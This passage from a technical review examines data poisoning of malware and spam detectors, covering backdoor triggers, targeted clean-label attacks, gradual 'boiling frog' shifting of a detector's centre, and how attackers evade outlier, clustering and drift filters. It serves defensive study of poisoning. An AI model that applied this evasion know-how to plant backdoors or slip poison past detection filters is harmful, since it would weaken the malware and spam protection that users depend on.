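The method depends on the poison being numerous or distinctive enough to determine v. If a share ε of a class lies at a distance δ from the rest, it adds ε(1 − ε)δ² to the variance in that direction. A group that makes up 2% of the class adds about 0.02δ², while one that makes up 0.1% adds about 0.001δ² and would have to be more than four times as far away to have the same effect. If the poison adds too little variance, v may reflect a natural difference instead, such as that between games and system utilities.

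The fifth filter that Koh and colleagues tested uses similar mathematics, singular value decomposition (SVD), in nearly the opposite way. It finds the main directions in the data and removes samples that those directions describe poorly. A poisoned group large enough to create its own main direction would pass this filter, although spectral signatures might catch it.

Clustering algorithms group similar samples. HDBSCAN and OPTICS, two that have been used in tests on malware, find dense regions and determine the number of clusters from the data. Poisoned files with the same trigger may form a small, dense cluster, but harmless programs built with the same tools may do so too, and the operator still needs a way to decide which clusters are suspect.

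An isolation forest splits the data at random values of randomly chosen features until each sample is alone. Unusual samples need fewer splits. If one program has 40 sections and all the others have fewer than 10, a single split between 10 and 40 isolates it.

### An adaptive attack on a spam filter

Koh and colleagues tested their five filters against availability poisoning on the Enron spam dataset, using a linear classifier that was trained once. Without poisoning, the classifier trained on 4,137 emails and misclassified about 3% of the test messages. The attacker added 3% more emails, or about 124, and the defender removed the most suspicious 5% of each class before training. The strongest attack raised the error rate to at least 23.7% against all five filters.

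The filters removed about 213 emails in total, well over the number the attacker had added. But that total was split between the two classes, and an attacker could put more poison into one of them.

The attacker was adaptive and knew the training data, the test data, the classifier and all five filters. The poisoned emails sat in a few tight groups, which made them look normal to the nearest-neighbour, SVD and loss filters, and they stayed within the limits of the sphere and slab filters. Koh and colleagues proved that grouping poison this way need not weaken an attack on linear classifiers of this type, provided the filter is fixed and allows a convex region for each class. Under those conditions, an attacker can use copies of just two samples to produce any model that many different samples could produce.

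The sphere filter was essential because, without its limit on distance, a few extreme emails could change the classifier almost arbitrarily. The slab and loss filters each lowered the error rate by a few percentage points, while the nearest-neighbour and SVD filters contributed almost nothing. The loss filter did much better when the defender used a different training procedure from the one the attacker had planned for, which suggests that the attack's success against this filter depended on accurate knowledge of the model.

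The same kind of attack barely affected a classifier of handwritten digits, so the results depend heavily on the data. The Enron dataset has more features (5,116) than training emails, which may make it easier for an attacker to evade the filters. The poisoned emails also had to get past only automatic filters. A person reading them might have noticed that the words did not form sentences or that the labels were wrong.

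The experiments did not include targeted poisoning. Koh and colleagues expect it to be easier because the attacker needs to change only a few predictions, and two of their three attack methods would work against chosen messages without modification.

### Backdoors in Windows malware

*Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2021) describes targeted, clean-label attacks. The researchers used EMBER, a public dataset with 600,000 labelled Windows programs for training, half of them malicious. The attacker added a trigger to 6,000 harmless programs, 1% of the training set, and could change only 17 features. The researchers trained the classifiers once on the poisoned data, then filtered the data and trained them again. They did not test a series of updates.

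One type of trigger used feature values that are rare in the dataset, and another, the blended trigger, used a combination of values that already occurs in many harmless programs. The defender ran each filter on the 32 features that mattered most to the classifier. The table shows how many files the filters removed when the classifier was LightGBM, a model built from decision trees.

| Filter | Rare values: poisoned files removed | Rare values: harmless files removed | Blended: poisoned files removed | Blended: harmless files removed |
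|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | 6,000 | 11,184 | 204 | 8,927 |
| Clustering (HDBSCAN) | 3,825 | 102,251 | 1,607 | 115,282 |
| Spectral signatures | 962 | 45,000 | 328 | 45,000 |

The isolation forest found every file with the rare-value trigger, and filtering cut the share of malware that got through with this trigger from 41% to less than 1%. The filter made almost no difference against the blended trigger, where the share fell from 17% to 16%.

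Against the blended trigger, the other two filters did worse than random removal. The spectral filter discarded 15% of the benign files. Removing 15% at random would have caught about 900 of the 6,000 poisoned files, but the filter caught only 328 with the blended trigger. With the rare-value trigger it caught 962, slightly more than random removal. Clustering removed 38% of the benign files but only 27% of the poisoned files with the blended trigger. By these two measures, the blended poison looked more typical than the average benign program.

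The isolation forest's success also depended on which features it used. With all 2,351 features, it found only about 1% of the poisoned files. In similar tests it found none in an Android dataset and 12.5% in a collection of PDF files. It is reasonable for the defender to use only the most important features, since a trigger made of unimportant ones would have little influence on the classifier, but the defender has to know that the attacker reasons this way.

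Clustering can also miss a small attack, because the algorithm was set to require at least 3,000 files per cluster. A backdoor with 6,000 poisoned files can form a cluster of that size, but the attack by Suciu and colleagues on individual Android apps used only 77 on average. Lowering the minimum would let smaller poisoned clusters form, along with many harmless ones.

### Scoring one cluster at a time

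*Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments* (Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes a later defence that combines clustering with loss. It needs no trusted data and works with any type of classifier. It assumes that all the poison carries benign labels and that the largest cluster of benign samples is clean.

The defender first uses a decision tree to choose the most informative features, 16 for Windows malware and four for network traffic, and clusters the benign samples by those features. The defender then trains a model on the largest cluster and all the malware, and measures the model's average loss on each remaining cluster. The defender adds the 5% of clusters with the lowest loss to the training data, retrains, and repeats until the training data includes 80% of the clusters.

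Poisoned clusters should be among those left over, because a model that has not trained on the trigger tends to make large errors on them. In one example with about 700 clusters, the researchers took the 20 with the highest loss and added them to the training data one at a time. The loss on the poisoned cluster barely fell until the model trained on that cluster.

The defender can discard the remaining clusters or "patch" them by replacing the values of their most important features with values from samples already accepted as clean. The table shows attack success rates for LightGBM on 60,000 EMBER files. The attacks used the more conspicuous types of trigger from the 2021 study.

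| Poisoning rate | No defence | Clusters discarded | Clusters patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 25% | 6% | 26% |
| 1% | 34% | 7% | 25% |
| 2% | 59% | 21% | 68% |
| 4% | 99% | 6% | not reported |

Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues also tried a more selective rule, which discards the clusters whose loss drops abnormally once the model has trained on them. This cut attack success to between 6% and 7% at all four poisoning rates. The rule also worked against the blended trigger that had defeated the earlier filters. At a poisoning rate of 4%, that trigger let 49% of malware through with no defence and 1.5% with this rule.

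The defender loses some clean data in exchange for these gains. The suspect clusters tend to be small, so a fifth of the clusters may hold much less than a fifth of the files, but those files are likely to include the less common kinds of legitimate software. The classifier wrongly flagged about 2.1% of harmless files when the defender discarded the suspect clusters and 1.6% when the defender patched them, a difference of roughly 4,000 to 5,000 false alarms per million harmless files.

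Patching gave little protection against the conspicuous triggers, and it made attacks with the blended trigger more successful. At a poisoning rate of 2%, it raised the success rate of those attacks from 19% to 36%.

Filtering harmed detection much more in a test on network traffic, where the classifiers had to recognise computers infected by a botnet. With a model built from decision trees, discarding a fifth of the clusters cut the attack's success rate from 51–88% to at most 6%, with F1 scores of 86% to 97%. A neural network given the same treatment scored only 46% to 65%, too low to be useful. The selective rule kept the tree model's F1 at about 97%, but at poisoning rates of 0.5% or more the attack still succeeded 30% to 53% of the time. When the attack used a stealthier trigger, designed to resemble normal traffic, the 80% rule accepted between 31% and 65% of the poison.

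All these tests used a fixed training set, and the malware figures are averages of only two runs. The attacks were not adapted to the defence. The researchers suggest that an attacker could mix important and unimportant features in the trigger, which would weaken the backdoor but make the poison less likely to cluster. They did not measure how well this would work.

### Separate poison for sixty targets

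In a backdoor attack, thousands of poisoned samples share a trigger that a filter can look for. An attacker who wants a detector to misclassify a few particular files doesn't need a shared trigger. Yang, Wang and colleagues used none in their attack on 30 malicious and 30 harmless programs. For each target program, the training data contained about 100 slightly altered copies with the wrong label.

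The researchers tested five filters on the features of each of their eight detectors. They removed the most suspicious 5% of each class, then retrained the detector from scratch. Three of the filters were spectral signatures, a combination of sphere and slab filtering, and a loss-based filter derived from backdoor defences that look for quickly learned samples. The other two were the backdoor defences Beatrix, which looks for abnormal correlations among a network's internal values, and SCAn, which tests whether a class is better described as a mixture of two groups.

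The experiment ran twice, once with combined labels from 13 antivirus engines and once with labels from Microsoft Defender alone. The table gives the average attack success rate across the eight detectors.

| Filter | 13 engines | Microsoft Defender |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.08% | 97.92% |
| Spectral signatures | 86.67% | 93.13% |
| Sphere and slab | 86.19% | 90.42% |
| SCAn | 84.29% | 92.50% |
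| Beatrix | 83.10% | 88.75% |
| Loss-based | 82.14% | 88.54% |

With the 13-engine labels, the best filter protected about six of the 60 targets on average. (The means of the individual detectors' results, 82.9% to 87.1% for the five filters, differ slightly from the published averages.) A few improvements were larger. Loss-based filtering reduced attack success from 100% to 55% on a detector that converts programs into images, and SCAn reduced it from 90% to 67% on one that analyses programs as graphs. In several other cases attack success rose by a few percentage points after filtering, so small differences between the filters may be due to chance.

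One possible explanation for the poor results is that 5% was too small an allowance. The class sizes show that it was not. The dataset had about 120,500 files in each class, and 70% of them went into the training set:

clean training files per class ≈ 0.7 × 120,500 ≈ 84,400

poisoned files per class ≈ 30 × 100 = 3,000

files removed per class ≈ 0.05 × (84,400 + 3,000) = 4,370

The poison was divided evenly between the classes, because copies of malicious targets were labelled benign and copies of benign targets were labelled malicious. A filter that ranked every poisoned file as more suspicious than every clean one would have removed all 3,000 poisoned files from each class, plus about 1,370 clean files. The paper's overall poisoning rate of 3.7% implies about 3,250 poisoned files per class, which is still fewer than the filter was allowed to remove. The filters failed because they ranked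 too many clean files as more suspicious than the poison.

The results include attack success but not the number of poisoned files each filter removed, which can only be estimated roughly. Yang, Wang and colleagues also ran the attack with less poison and no defence. With the 13-engine labels, average success was 56% with five poisoned files per target, 70% with ten, 82% with 25 and 83% with 50. If a filter had removed 90 of every 100 poisoned files, success should have fallen to around 70%. It was 82% to 87% with the filters, which suggests that at least a quarter of the poison survived even the best one. This estimate assumes that each filter removed a similar share of the poison for every target and that losing clean files had little effect.

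A filter could therefore have done much better than random removal and still have given little protection. Even if it had removed 95% of the poison, about five files per target would have remained, enough for the attack to succeed more than half the time.

Yang, Wang and colleagues say the defences failed because the changes are small. The poisoned files are valid programs that remain close to normal samples in the features the detectors use, while most of the defences look for outliers, abnormal loss or a common trigger.

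The attack's structure probably contributed too. The copies of one target are close neighbours, so a model can fit them easily, and they make up only about 0.1% of their class. Since the 30 targets in each class are different programs, their copies are unlikely to share one direction that a spectral filter could find. The attacker had not designed the poison to evade these filters.

A filter could also detect the attack by looking for near-identical copies. Yang, Wang and colleagues recommend finding groups of very similar files and limiting how many from each group enter the training set. One way to find these groups is with fuzzy hashes, which give similar files similar fingerprints. They did not test this defence. By their figures, a limit of five copies per target would still leave average attack success at 56%, and an attacker who knew about the limit could make the copies less alike.

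As far as the published experiments show, nobody has tested the 2024 cluster-scoring defence on this attack either. The defence assumes that samples labelled malicious are not poisoned, and half of this attack's poison would violate that assumption.

### Poison that these filters catch

Filters are most reliable against wrong labels on scattered, ordinary samples. When Koh and colleagues flipped the labels of existing emails and added them to the training set, the attack did far less damage than their own method. None of the older attacks they tried could get past the filters. One that was designed without regard to the loss filter raised the spam classifier's error rate to only 10% when the defender used that filter. Filters can catch a lone spam message labelled as legitimate because it is often far from the class average and hard for the model to fit. The files in the 60-target attack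 also had wrong labels, but each target had about 100 copies, which reinforced one another in training.

*Automated Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Malware Detection Systems* (Chen, Xue and colleagues, 2017) describes KuafuDet, an early filter for Android malware that used similarity to catch mislabelled apps. The filter first selected the apps that a classifier rated most clearly benign or malicious, on the assumption that these were free of poison. It then compared the other training apps with them and relabelled the suspicious ones as malware.

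In a test of untargeted poisoning, the strongest attack raised the share of malware that one classifier missed from 4.9% to 62.6%. KuafuDet's similarity check reduced that share to 12.6%. KuafuDet can retrain periodically, but these figures do not cover an attack across successive updates. Its designers acknowledged that it would sometimes relabel legitimate apps, such as messaging apps that share sensitive functions with malware, and that attackers might be able to infer its similarity thresholds.

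Dense clusters of poisoned samples get past nearest-neighbour filters, but a clustering algorithm can find them if they are large enough and the defender examines the right features. The defender can then judge the whole group at once, which avoids the problem of poisoned samples that look harmless individually.

Filters succeed most clearly against strong triggers that many files share. In the EMBER tests, an isolation forest eliminated the rare-value trigger while discarding at most about 4% of the harmless files. It missed the blended trigger, but that trigger was weaker even without the filter, letting through 17% of malware compared with 41% for the rare-value trigger. The filter is therefore worth running against backdoors, because attackers who evade it have to accept a weaker trigger. An attacker who wants only one particular file to pass can avoid this trade-off, since the poison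 only needs to resemble that file.

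## Why do filters lose power when the data keep changing?

Operators retrain a detector so that it can learn from files or messages that differ from its earlier training data. Most filters treat that difference as a sign of poison, so they tend to discard the samples that make retraining worthwhile. Loosening the filter lets those samples in, along with more of the poison.

Drift detectors and poisoning filters sometimes use the same measurement. CADE, a drift detector, ranks new files by how far they lie from the centre of each known class. In the retraining process that Yang, Lie and Papernot studied, the operator adds the highest-ranked files to the training set. A sphere filter also measures distance from the centre of a class, but the operator discards the farthest files. An operator who ran both on the same representation of the files would discard many of the samples that CADE had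 just selected.

New malware families appear too often for this problem to be rare. In the 2024 data used in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, between 27% and 50% of each month's families had not appeared the month before.

### A batch of 10,000 samples

Suppose a month's batch contains 9,780 ordinary samples, 200 from a new malware family and 20 that an attacker has poisoned. The filter scores each sample by how unusual it is. The table shows what a strict and a loose threshold might remove, using illustrative removal rates.

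| Samples | In the batch | Strict threshold removes | Loose threshold removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9,780 | 293 (3%) | 49 (0.5%) |
| New family | 200 | 180 (90%) | 40 (20%) |
| Poisoned | 20 | 15 (75%) | 2 (10%) |

The strict threshold removes 15 of the 20 poisoned samples but leaves the detector only 20 examples of the new family. The loose threshold keeps 160 examples of the family but also lets through 18 of the poisoned samples. The five poisoned samples that pass the strict threshold could still be enough for an attack to work. In the 60-target attack by Yang, Wang and colleagues, five poisoned files per target succeeded 56% of the time.

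A threshold in between doesn't solve the problem if the poison and the new family have similar scores. Even if a filter flagged exactly the 220 samples that are not ordinary, about 91% of its flags would be wrong. Analysts could sort the flagged samples by hand, but 220 is more than the 200 apps a month that Chen, Ding and Wagner allowed for labelling in their main comparison. The strict threshold removes 488.

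The result is worse if the poison resembles ordinary samples, as the blended trigger did in the tests on Windows malware. A strict filter might then remove 180 members of the new family and none of the poison.

### The trade-off in a test on Windows programs

*Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines* (Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz, 2026) measured both kinds of loss. Its filter uses three classifiers, one trained on a program's byte statistics, one on its text strings and libraries, and one on its structure. A new file enters the training set only if all three agree on it.

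The filter removed 95.6% of the most heavily modified poison and kept 84.5% of the clean files. At those rates, it would remove 19 of the 20 poisoned samples in the batch above and about 1,550 of the 9,980 clean ones. The structural classifier alone caught 94.2% of the poison, so the other two classifiers added little. The byte classifier wrongly flagged 17.6% of harmless files in a separate test and may account for much of the lost clean data.

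The poison consisted of malicious programs labelled benign. This was availability poisoning, because it lowered the detection of malware in general. The heavily modified files reduced recall from 94.7% to 93.1%, while a lighter modification reduced it to 86.0% with less than half as many files. Dolejš and colleagues say the lighter changes are easy for the structural classifier to detect, but give no removal rate for them.

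The paper trains the detector on one poisoned batch and leaves repeated poisoning to future work. It also doesn't describe dividing the files by date, so the filter might reject more clean files in a real update than it did in the experiment.

### Ageing reference data

Every filter needs a reference for what is normal, such as the average of each class or a set of trusted files, and that reference goes out of date just as a classifier does. In *Is It Overkill?*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues studied why a classifier goes out of date, using unpoisoned Android apps from 2015 to 2021. Retraining the classifier every month on the latest three months of apps kept its F1 score high.

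In the same study, the detector worked about as well in 2021 with a list of 20,000 features chosen in early 2015 as with a list updated every month, although only about 2,100 of the original features still appeared in any app. Most of the detector's decline came from changes in how often known features occurred and in what combinations. Updating the feature list therefore can't fix a filter's old reference. The reference needs new samples, which an attacker may have poisoned.

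Some features age more slowly than others. In *Tracking Concept Drift in Malware Families*, Singh, Walenstein and Lakhotia (2012) examined more than 3,500 samples from three malware families over five years. They first removed the packing, the outer layer of compression or encryption that disguises a program. The pairs of consecutive machine instructions underneath had hardly changed, and retraining a classifier made almost no difference to its accuracy.

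A filter that used such features might keep its reference for longer. But Singh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to most malware, and they studied change within known families. A filter also has to handle new families, for which an old reference has no examples.

### When honest change and an attack look the same

Suppose a batch of 20 harmless apps arrives for retraining, all with the same unusual combination of permissions. A legitimate developer may have released a new kind of app, or an attacker may have built them so that the detector will later pass a spying program with the same permissions. If the developer and the attacker could produce exactly the same batch, a filter that uses only the batch must treat both cases alike. Keeping the apps would let the attack through, while discarding them would prevent the detector from learning about legitimate software.

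Deciding at random doesn't help. If the filter keeps the apps with probability p, its two error rates are

P(discards honest apps) + P(keeps poisoned apps) = (1 − p) + p = 1

so at least one of them is 50% or higher. This holds however the filter works and however much computing power it has. The operator could assume that attacks are rare and keep everything, which would usually be right, but a targeted attacker needs to succeed only once.

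A theorem in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) shows how few samples an attacker may need to replace to imitate an honest change in the data. Let U be the distribution of current data and V the distribution that some honest change would produce. The total variation distance δ between U and V is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. An attacker can turn a batch of N samples from U into one that follows V exactly by replacing δN samples on average. If δ is 0.002 and N is 10,000, that is an average of 20 samples. No statistical test on the batch can then distinguish the attack from the honest change.

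The theorem assumes an attacker who knows both distributions and can remove samples as well as add them. Someone who uploads files can only add samples, and the files have to work. If the imitation is imperfect, a filter may be able to use the differences, so the argument sets only a worst-case limit.

Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, expect outlier filters to catch some isolated corrupted samples if there are few. But if an attacker's samples form a coherent group, they look like a new pattern in the data, and outlier filters miss them. They also point out that a learner that treats everything new as corrupted can't adapt.

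### Evidence from outside the batch

To tell the two cases apart, the operator needs information that the attacker has not been able to imitate, such as where the samples came from. If 200 members of a new malware family arrive from 150 unrelated customers and 20 unusual files come from two new accounts, the operator has a reason to treat the two groups differently, even if their features are equally unusual. The attacker could hide this pattern by using more accounts.

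The operator can also hold back suspicious samples until it is clear whether they reflect genuine drift. Korycki and Krawczyk suggest that genuine drift should become more prominent over time, while attacks may come and go and usually make up a small part of the data. But a small genuine family may never become prominent, and a patient attacker can keep sending files. Waiting for antivirus verdicts to settle is slow too, and the detector can't learn from the held-back samples in the meantime.

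Trusted labels can settle some cases sooner. If analysts checked a random 200 of the 488 samples that the strict threshold removed, they would recover about 74 members of the new family and see about six of the 15 poisoned samples. They would recognise poisoned samples with wrong labels, but clean-label poison would pass the check. Korycki and Krawczyk observe that poison also uses up the labelling budget, even when analysts identify it.

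### Gradual poisoning

An operator can keep a filter's reference current by adding each new sample that passes. An attacker may then be able to move the reference in small steps that each look acceptable. Researchers call this "boiling frog" poisoning, after the story of a frog that fails to notice slowly heating water.

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, worked out how quickly this can happen. Their detector stores the average c of n normal samples and flags a new sample x if ‖x − c‖ > r, where r is a fixed radius. It works like a sphere filter whose centre moves after every accepted sample. They assume a worst-case attacker who always knows the centre, and first let this attacker supply all the new data. The displacement D is the distance the centre has moved towards the attacker's goal, measured in radii.

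If the detector keeps all its data, each new sample counts for less than the one before. The k-th sample can move the centre by at most r/(n + k), so after i samples

D ≤ 1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i) ≤ ln(1 + i/n)

The last step holds because the sum is smaller than the area under the curve 1/x between n and n + i. If the detector instead forgets old data and always averages n samples, each new one can move the centre by r/n, and

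D = i/n

Solving both for a displacement of five radii with n = 100 gives

keeping everything: i ≥ 100 × (e⁵ − 1) ≈ 14,700

forgetting: i = 100 × 5 = 500

(Adding up the series exactly, instead of using the logarithm, gives about 14,800.)

The second formula is exact if the detector removes a copy of the current average whenever it adds a sample, and it holds on average if the detector removes a random sample. Kloft and Laskov treat removing the oldest sample as essentially equivalent, but removing the oldest makes the detector easier to move. The oldest samples lie behind the moving centre, so replacing one shifts the average by more than r/n. Under this rule, the same calculation gives about 270 samples instead of 500. The three-month window that Chen, Zhang and colleagues used for retraining also drops the oldest data, although their classifier is not a centroid detector.

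Keeping every sample also slows adaptation to legitimate changes. Once the detector has stored 10,000 samples, another 100 from a new normal pattern move its centre only 1% of the way towards that pattern. A detector that averages 100 samples moves about 63% of the way, provided it accepts the new ones.

A long memory provides much less protection over short distances. When Kloft and Laskov tested their detector on real web requests and 20 types of attack on web servers, the attacks lay only 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the boundary. To move the centre by 0.18 radii, an attacker needs 0.18n samples if the detector discards old samples and about 0.20n if it keeps them all. Keeping them all therefore multiplies the number of samples the attacker needs by only about 1.1, compared with almost 30 in the five-radius example.

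### An attacker with part of the traffic

The results change if honest samples keep arriving, because each one pulls the centre back. Suppose a detector averages n samples and the attacker supplies a share ν of the new data. An average step pushes the centre forward by ν/n and pulls it back by (1 − ν)D/n. These balance when

D = ν / (1 − ν)

The attacker's share of the traffic limits the expected displacement of the centre, however long the attack lasts. An attacker with 5% of the traffic can move the centre by about 0.05 radii, and an attacker with half of it can move the centre by one radius. Moving it five radii takes 83% of the traffic. A longer memory slows the attack but doesn't change this limit.

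For the 20 web attacks, the formula gives a required share of 5.5% to 15.2% of the traffic. Kloft and Laskov checked the prediction by simulating one attack that needed 15.2%. The attack failed with 14% and succeeded with 16%. This is one of the more relevant tests for retrained detectors because it involved targeted poisoning of a detector that updated itself continuously, though it used web traffic and not malware files or email.

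The limit assumes that the average of the honest data stays the same. If that average moves towards the attacker's goal, the detector follows it, and the attacker doesn't have to shift the detector as far. Suppose an attack must move the detector's centre by 0.18 radii, and drift in the honest data accounts for 0.10 of that. Once the centre has caught up with the drift, the attacker needs to control only 0.08 / 1.08, or about 7%, of the traffic instead of 15%.

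Kloft and Laskov also propose switching off updates when false alarms exceed a fixed rate, because a displaced centre starts to exclude honest samples. In their tests, 0.5% was a workable limit. But drift in honest data causes false alarms too, so this safeguard could stop updates when they matter most.

### Why small groups are hardest to protect

The centroid detector has a single centre, which all honest samples help hold in place. But a new family in a malware classifier may have only a few honest samples to counter the poison.

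Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, studied attacks that make a model misclassify one group of similar inputs while it handles the rest normally. They proved that some learners have no defence against these attacks. Their theorem assumes that the data form k separate groups, the learner knows which group each sample belongs to, and there are two possible labels. The learner gives every member of a group the more common label among that group's training samples.

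The attacker copies the samples in the smallest group and reverses their labels. If n clean samples are divided into k groups, the smallest group has at most n/k samples, so the attacker needs to add at most n/k. The learner can't tell whether the original or the reversed labels are correct, because it uses no other information about the group.

Attacking a group that makes up a small share α of the data takes even less poison. The group will have about αn samples, and 2αn poisoned samples are very likely to be enough. For a group that makes up 1% of 1,000 samples, that is 20 poisoned samples. Jagielski and colleagues state the probability of success as at least 1 − exp(−αn/2), or 99.3% here. The standard form of the inequality they use supports a slightly weaker guarantee, 1 − exp(−αn/3), or 96.4%. *Fragile Giants* (2024) extends the argument to attackers who reverse the labels of existing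 samples, who need to change just over half of the group.

Under these assumptions, filtering can make an attack easier. If a new family has 200 correctly labelled samples, an attacker needs 200 mislabelled ones to match them. If a strict filter keeps only 20 of the correctly labelled samples, the attacker needs only 20 mislabelled ones that pass the filter.

The theorem does not cover clean-label poisoning, because the attack it describes relies on wrong labels. It also applies only to defences without human input, and Jagielski and colleagues suggest that a varied, carefully labelled validation set could reveal an attack. Some nearest-neighbour and linear models fit the theorem's assumptions, but for neural networks in general the evidence is only experimental. In the researchers' tests, no group's accuracy fell to zero, even when poisoned examples outnumbered the group two to one.

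They also tested filters on neural networks trained on a fixed dataset to classify faces and film reviews. Activation clustering groups samples by the network's internal values. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the targeted group lost.

| Data | Filter | Poison found | Training data removed | Loss before filtering | Loss after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Activation clustering | 100% | 25.7% | 22.2 | 18.8 |
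| Faces | Spectral signatures | 45.0% | 15% | 22.2 | 29.0 |
| Film reviews | Activation clustering | 44.7% | 31.1% | 50.6 | 47.7 |
| Film reviews | Spectral signatures | 13.3% | 15% | 50.6 | 51.7 |

Activation clustering detected every poisoned face, but filtering restored only 3.4 points of accuracy on the targeted group. Jagielski and colleagues attribute this to the clean data that the filter removed along with the poison.

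A filter can also remove genuine samples instead of the poisoned ones that conflict with them. In a small artificial example, a group had 20 genuine samples and 30 poisoned ones. The model learned the poisoned labels, so the genuine samples had the highest loss and a loss-based filter discarded them. On the face data, the same filter eliminated a 48-point drop in performance for one group but increased the drop for another from 24 points to 26.

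### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

Wang, Levine and Feizi proposed a more general limit. Take one input, such as a particular file. Let n be the smallest number of clean training samples, drawn at random, from which the best possible learner would classify that input correctly with some fixed probability. The Lethal Dose Conjecture states that, with a training set of N samples, every defence fails on that input once the number of poisoned samples reaches roughly

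N / n

up to a constant factor. If random sets of n samples usually include some poison, even the best learner can't get a clean view of the task.

Suppose N is 100,000 and the constant is 1. If a learner needs 50 random samples to recognise a file from a common family, the limit is 2,000 poisoned samples. If it needs 10,000 to recognise a file from a rare family, because few of the samples are related to that file, the limit is ten.

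The conjecture assumes an attacker who knows the distribution of clean data and can both add and remove samples. Wang and colleagues proved it for three simplified problems. In the first, the classes form perfectly separate clusters and the learner only has to match each cluster to a label. In the second, the inputs have nothing in common and the learner must memorise every label. In the third, each class follows a normal distribution with the same spread in every direction. Malware and spam don't fit any of these closely, so the limit remains a conjecture for them.

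*What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) argues that the conjecture may overstate the danger of availability poisoning, because samples that harm one prediction may not harm others. This objection doesn't apply when the attacker has a single target.

The conjecture also assumes that all clean samples come from one fixed distribution. If only the latest 10,000 of the 100,000 samples are informative about current malware, it seems reasonable to use 10,000 as N, which would lower the limit for the rare family from ten poisoned samples to one. This goes beyond what Wang and colleagues proved or tested. They experimented on images, without drift, and tested ensembles of models trained on separate parts of the data, not filters.

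### Filters over several updates

A filter's mistakes can add up over repeated updates. If an attacker sends 20 poisoned samples a month and the filter misses five of them, a detector that keeps all its training data will have accumulated 60 after a year. The targeted attacks by Suciu and colleagues on an Android classifier used an average of 77 poisoned samples. A detector that trains only on the latest three months of data would never have more than 15, but each would be a larger share of its training data.

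A limited search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment that tested a sample filter against targeted poisoning over several updates of a malware or spam detector, though one may exist. The closest studies cover parts of the problem. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* tests malware detectors over five monthly periods, but against evasion rather than poisoning. *More Is Never Less* (2026) evaluates malware detectors over 30 months, from July 2022 to December 2024. In one setting, the attacker modifies every malware sample from January 2022 onwards, but the defence is a model designed to resist such changes, not a filter.

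*Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks* (2026) combines filtering with repeated training, but for image recognition. The system filters the data for each new task before learning it, without access to the images from earlier tasks. According to the paper, if poison gets past the filter, methods that preserve what a model has learned can also preserve a backdoor, and updates strong enough to remove the backdoor can damage the model's legitimate knowledge.

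## Can drift detectors tell an attack from real change?

Operators use drift detectors to find files that a classifier is likely to get wrong, or to decide when to retrain it. If a drift detector also recognised poison, they wouldn't need a separate filter for it. Some drift detectors have made attacks less successful in experiments, but those experiments don't show that any detector can tell a convincing attack from real change.

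### CADE: distance to a class centre

*CADE* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2021) explains how the drift detector of that name scores files. Distances between files mean little when each file has thousands of features, so CADE first compresses the features with an autoencoder. This is a neural network that turns each file into a short list of numbers and then tries to reconstruct the original features from that list. Training minimises

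loss = mean ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × mean [(1 − yᵢⱼ) dᵢⱼ² + yᵢⱼ max(0, m − dᵢⱼ)²]

The first term is the reconstruction error, the difference between a file's features x and the reconstruction x̂. The rest is the contrastive loss, which compares pairs of files, and λ sets its weight. The distance between the compressed versions of files i and j is dᵢⱼ, and yᵢⱼ is 0 if the two files belong to the same class and 1 if they don't. With a margin m of 10, two benign files that are 2 apart add 4 to the contrastive loss. A benign file and a malicious one that are 2 apart add 64, but they add nothing once they are at least 10 apart. Training therefore groups each class tightly, well away from the others.

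To score a new file x, CADE measures its distance d_c from the centre of each class c and compares it with the median distance M_c for that class's training files:

A_c(x) = |d_c(x) − M_c| / MAD_c

MAD_c is a constant times the median absolute deviation, which measures how much the training files' distances typically vary. A file's drift score is its lowest A_c across the classes, so a file counts as drifting only if it fits no class. CADE flags files that score above 3.5. Suppose benign files typically lie 1.0 from their centre, with a MAD_c of 0.2. A file 1.4 away scores 2 for the benign class and passes. A file 3.0 away scores 10, and CADE flags it unless it fits the malware class.

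In a test without poisoning, CADE was trained on ten families of Windows malware and detected 153 of 160 families that were new to it. Its designers assumed that the training data contained no poisoned or mislabelled samples, and left attacks on CADE to future work.

Because CADE takes the lowest score, a malicious file that the classifier calls benign gets a low drift score if it lies close to CADE's malware centre, and analysts won't see it. *Going Proactive and Explanatory Against Malware Concept Drift* (2024) makes the related criticism that CADE's autoencoder is independent of the classifier, so it can miss patterns the classifier depends on.

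### Transcendent: how credible is the verdict?

Transcendent, which Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020) present in *Transcending Transcend*, checks whether a new file resembles the known files in the class that the classifier has assigned to it. It starts from a nonconformity measure α, a number that is higher for more unusual files. For a linear classifier, α can be the distance from the decision boundary with a minus sign, so the files closest to the boundary count as the most unusual. Transcendent then calculates a p-value for each class:

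p_c(x) = (number of known files in class c with α ≥ α(x)) / (number of known files in class c)

If 30 of 100 known benign files are at least as unusual as the new file, its p-value for the benign class is 0.30. A verdict's credibility is the file's p-value for the predicted class, and its confidence is 1 minus the highest p-value for any other class. If this file's p-value for malware is 0.10, a benign verdict has a credibility of 0.30 and a confidence of 0.90.

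In the original design, the operator sets a minimum credibility for each class and quarantines files that fall below it, for example for analysts to inspect. Barbero and colleagues trained an Android classifier on apps from 2014 and tested it on apps from the next four years, without retraining or poisoning. With two of the three versions of Transcendent, the F1 score on accepted apps stayed above 0.8 for two years, which doubled the classifier's useful life. Transcendent rejected about 26 apps a day on average, well below the 80 that an earlier study estimated an average company could label.

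### Attacking the classifier and the drift detector together

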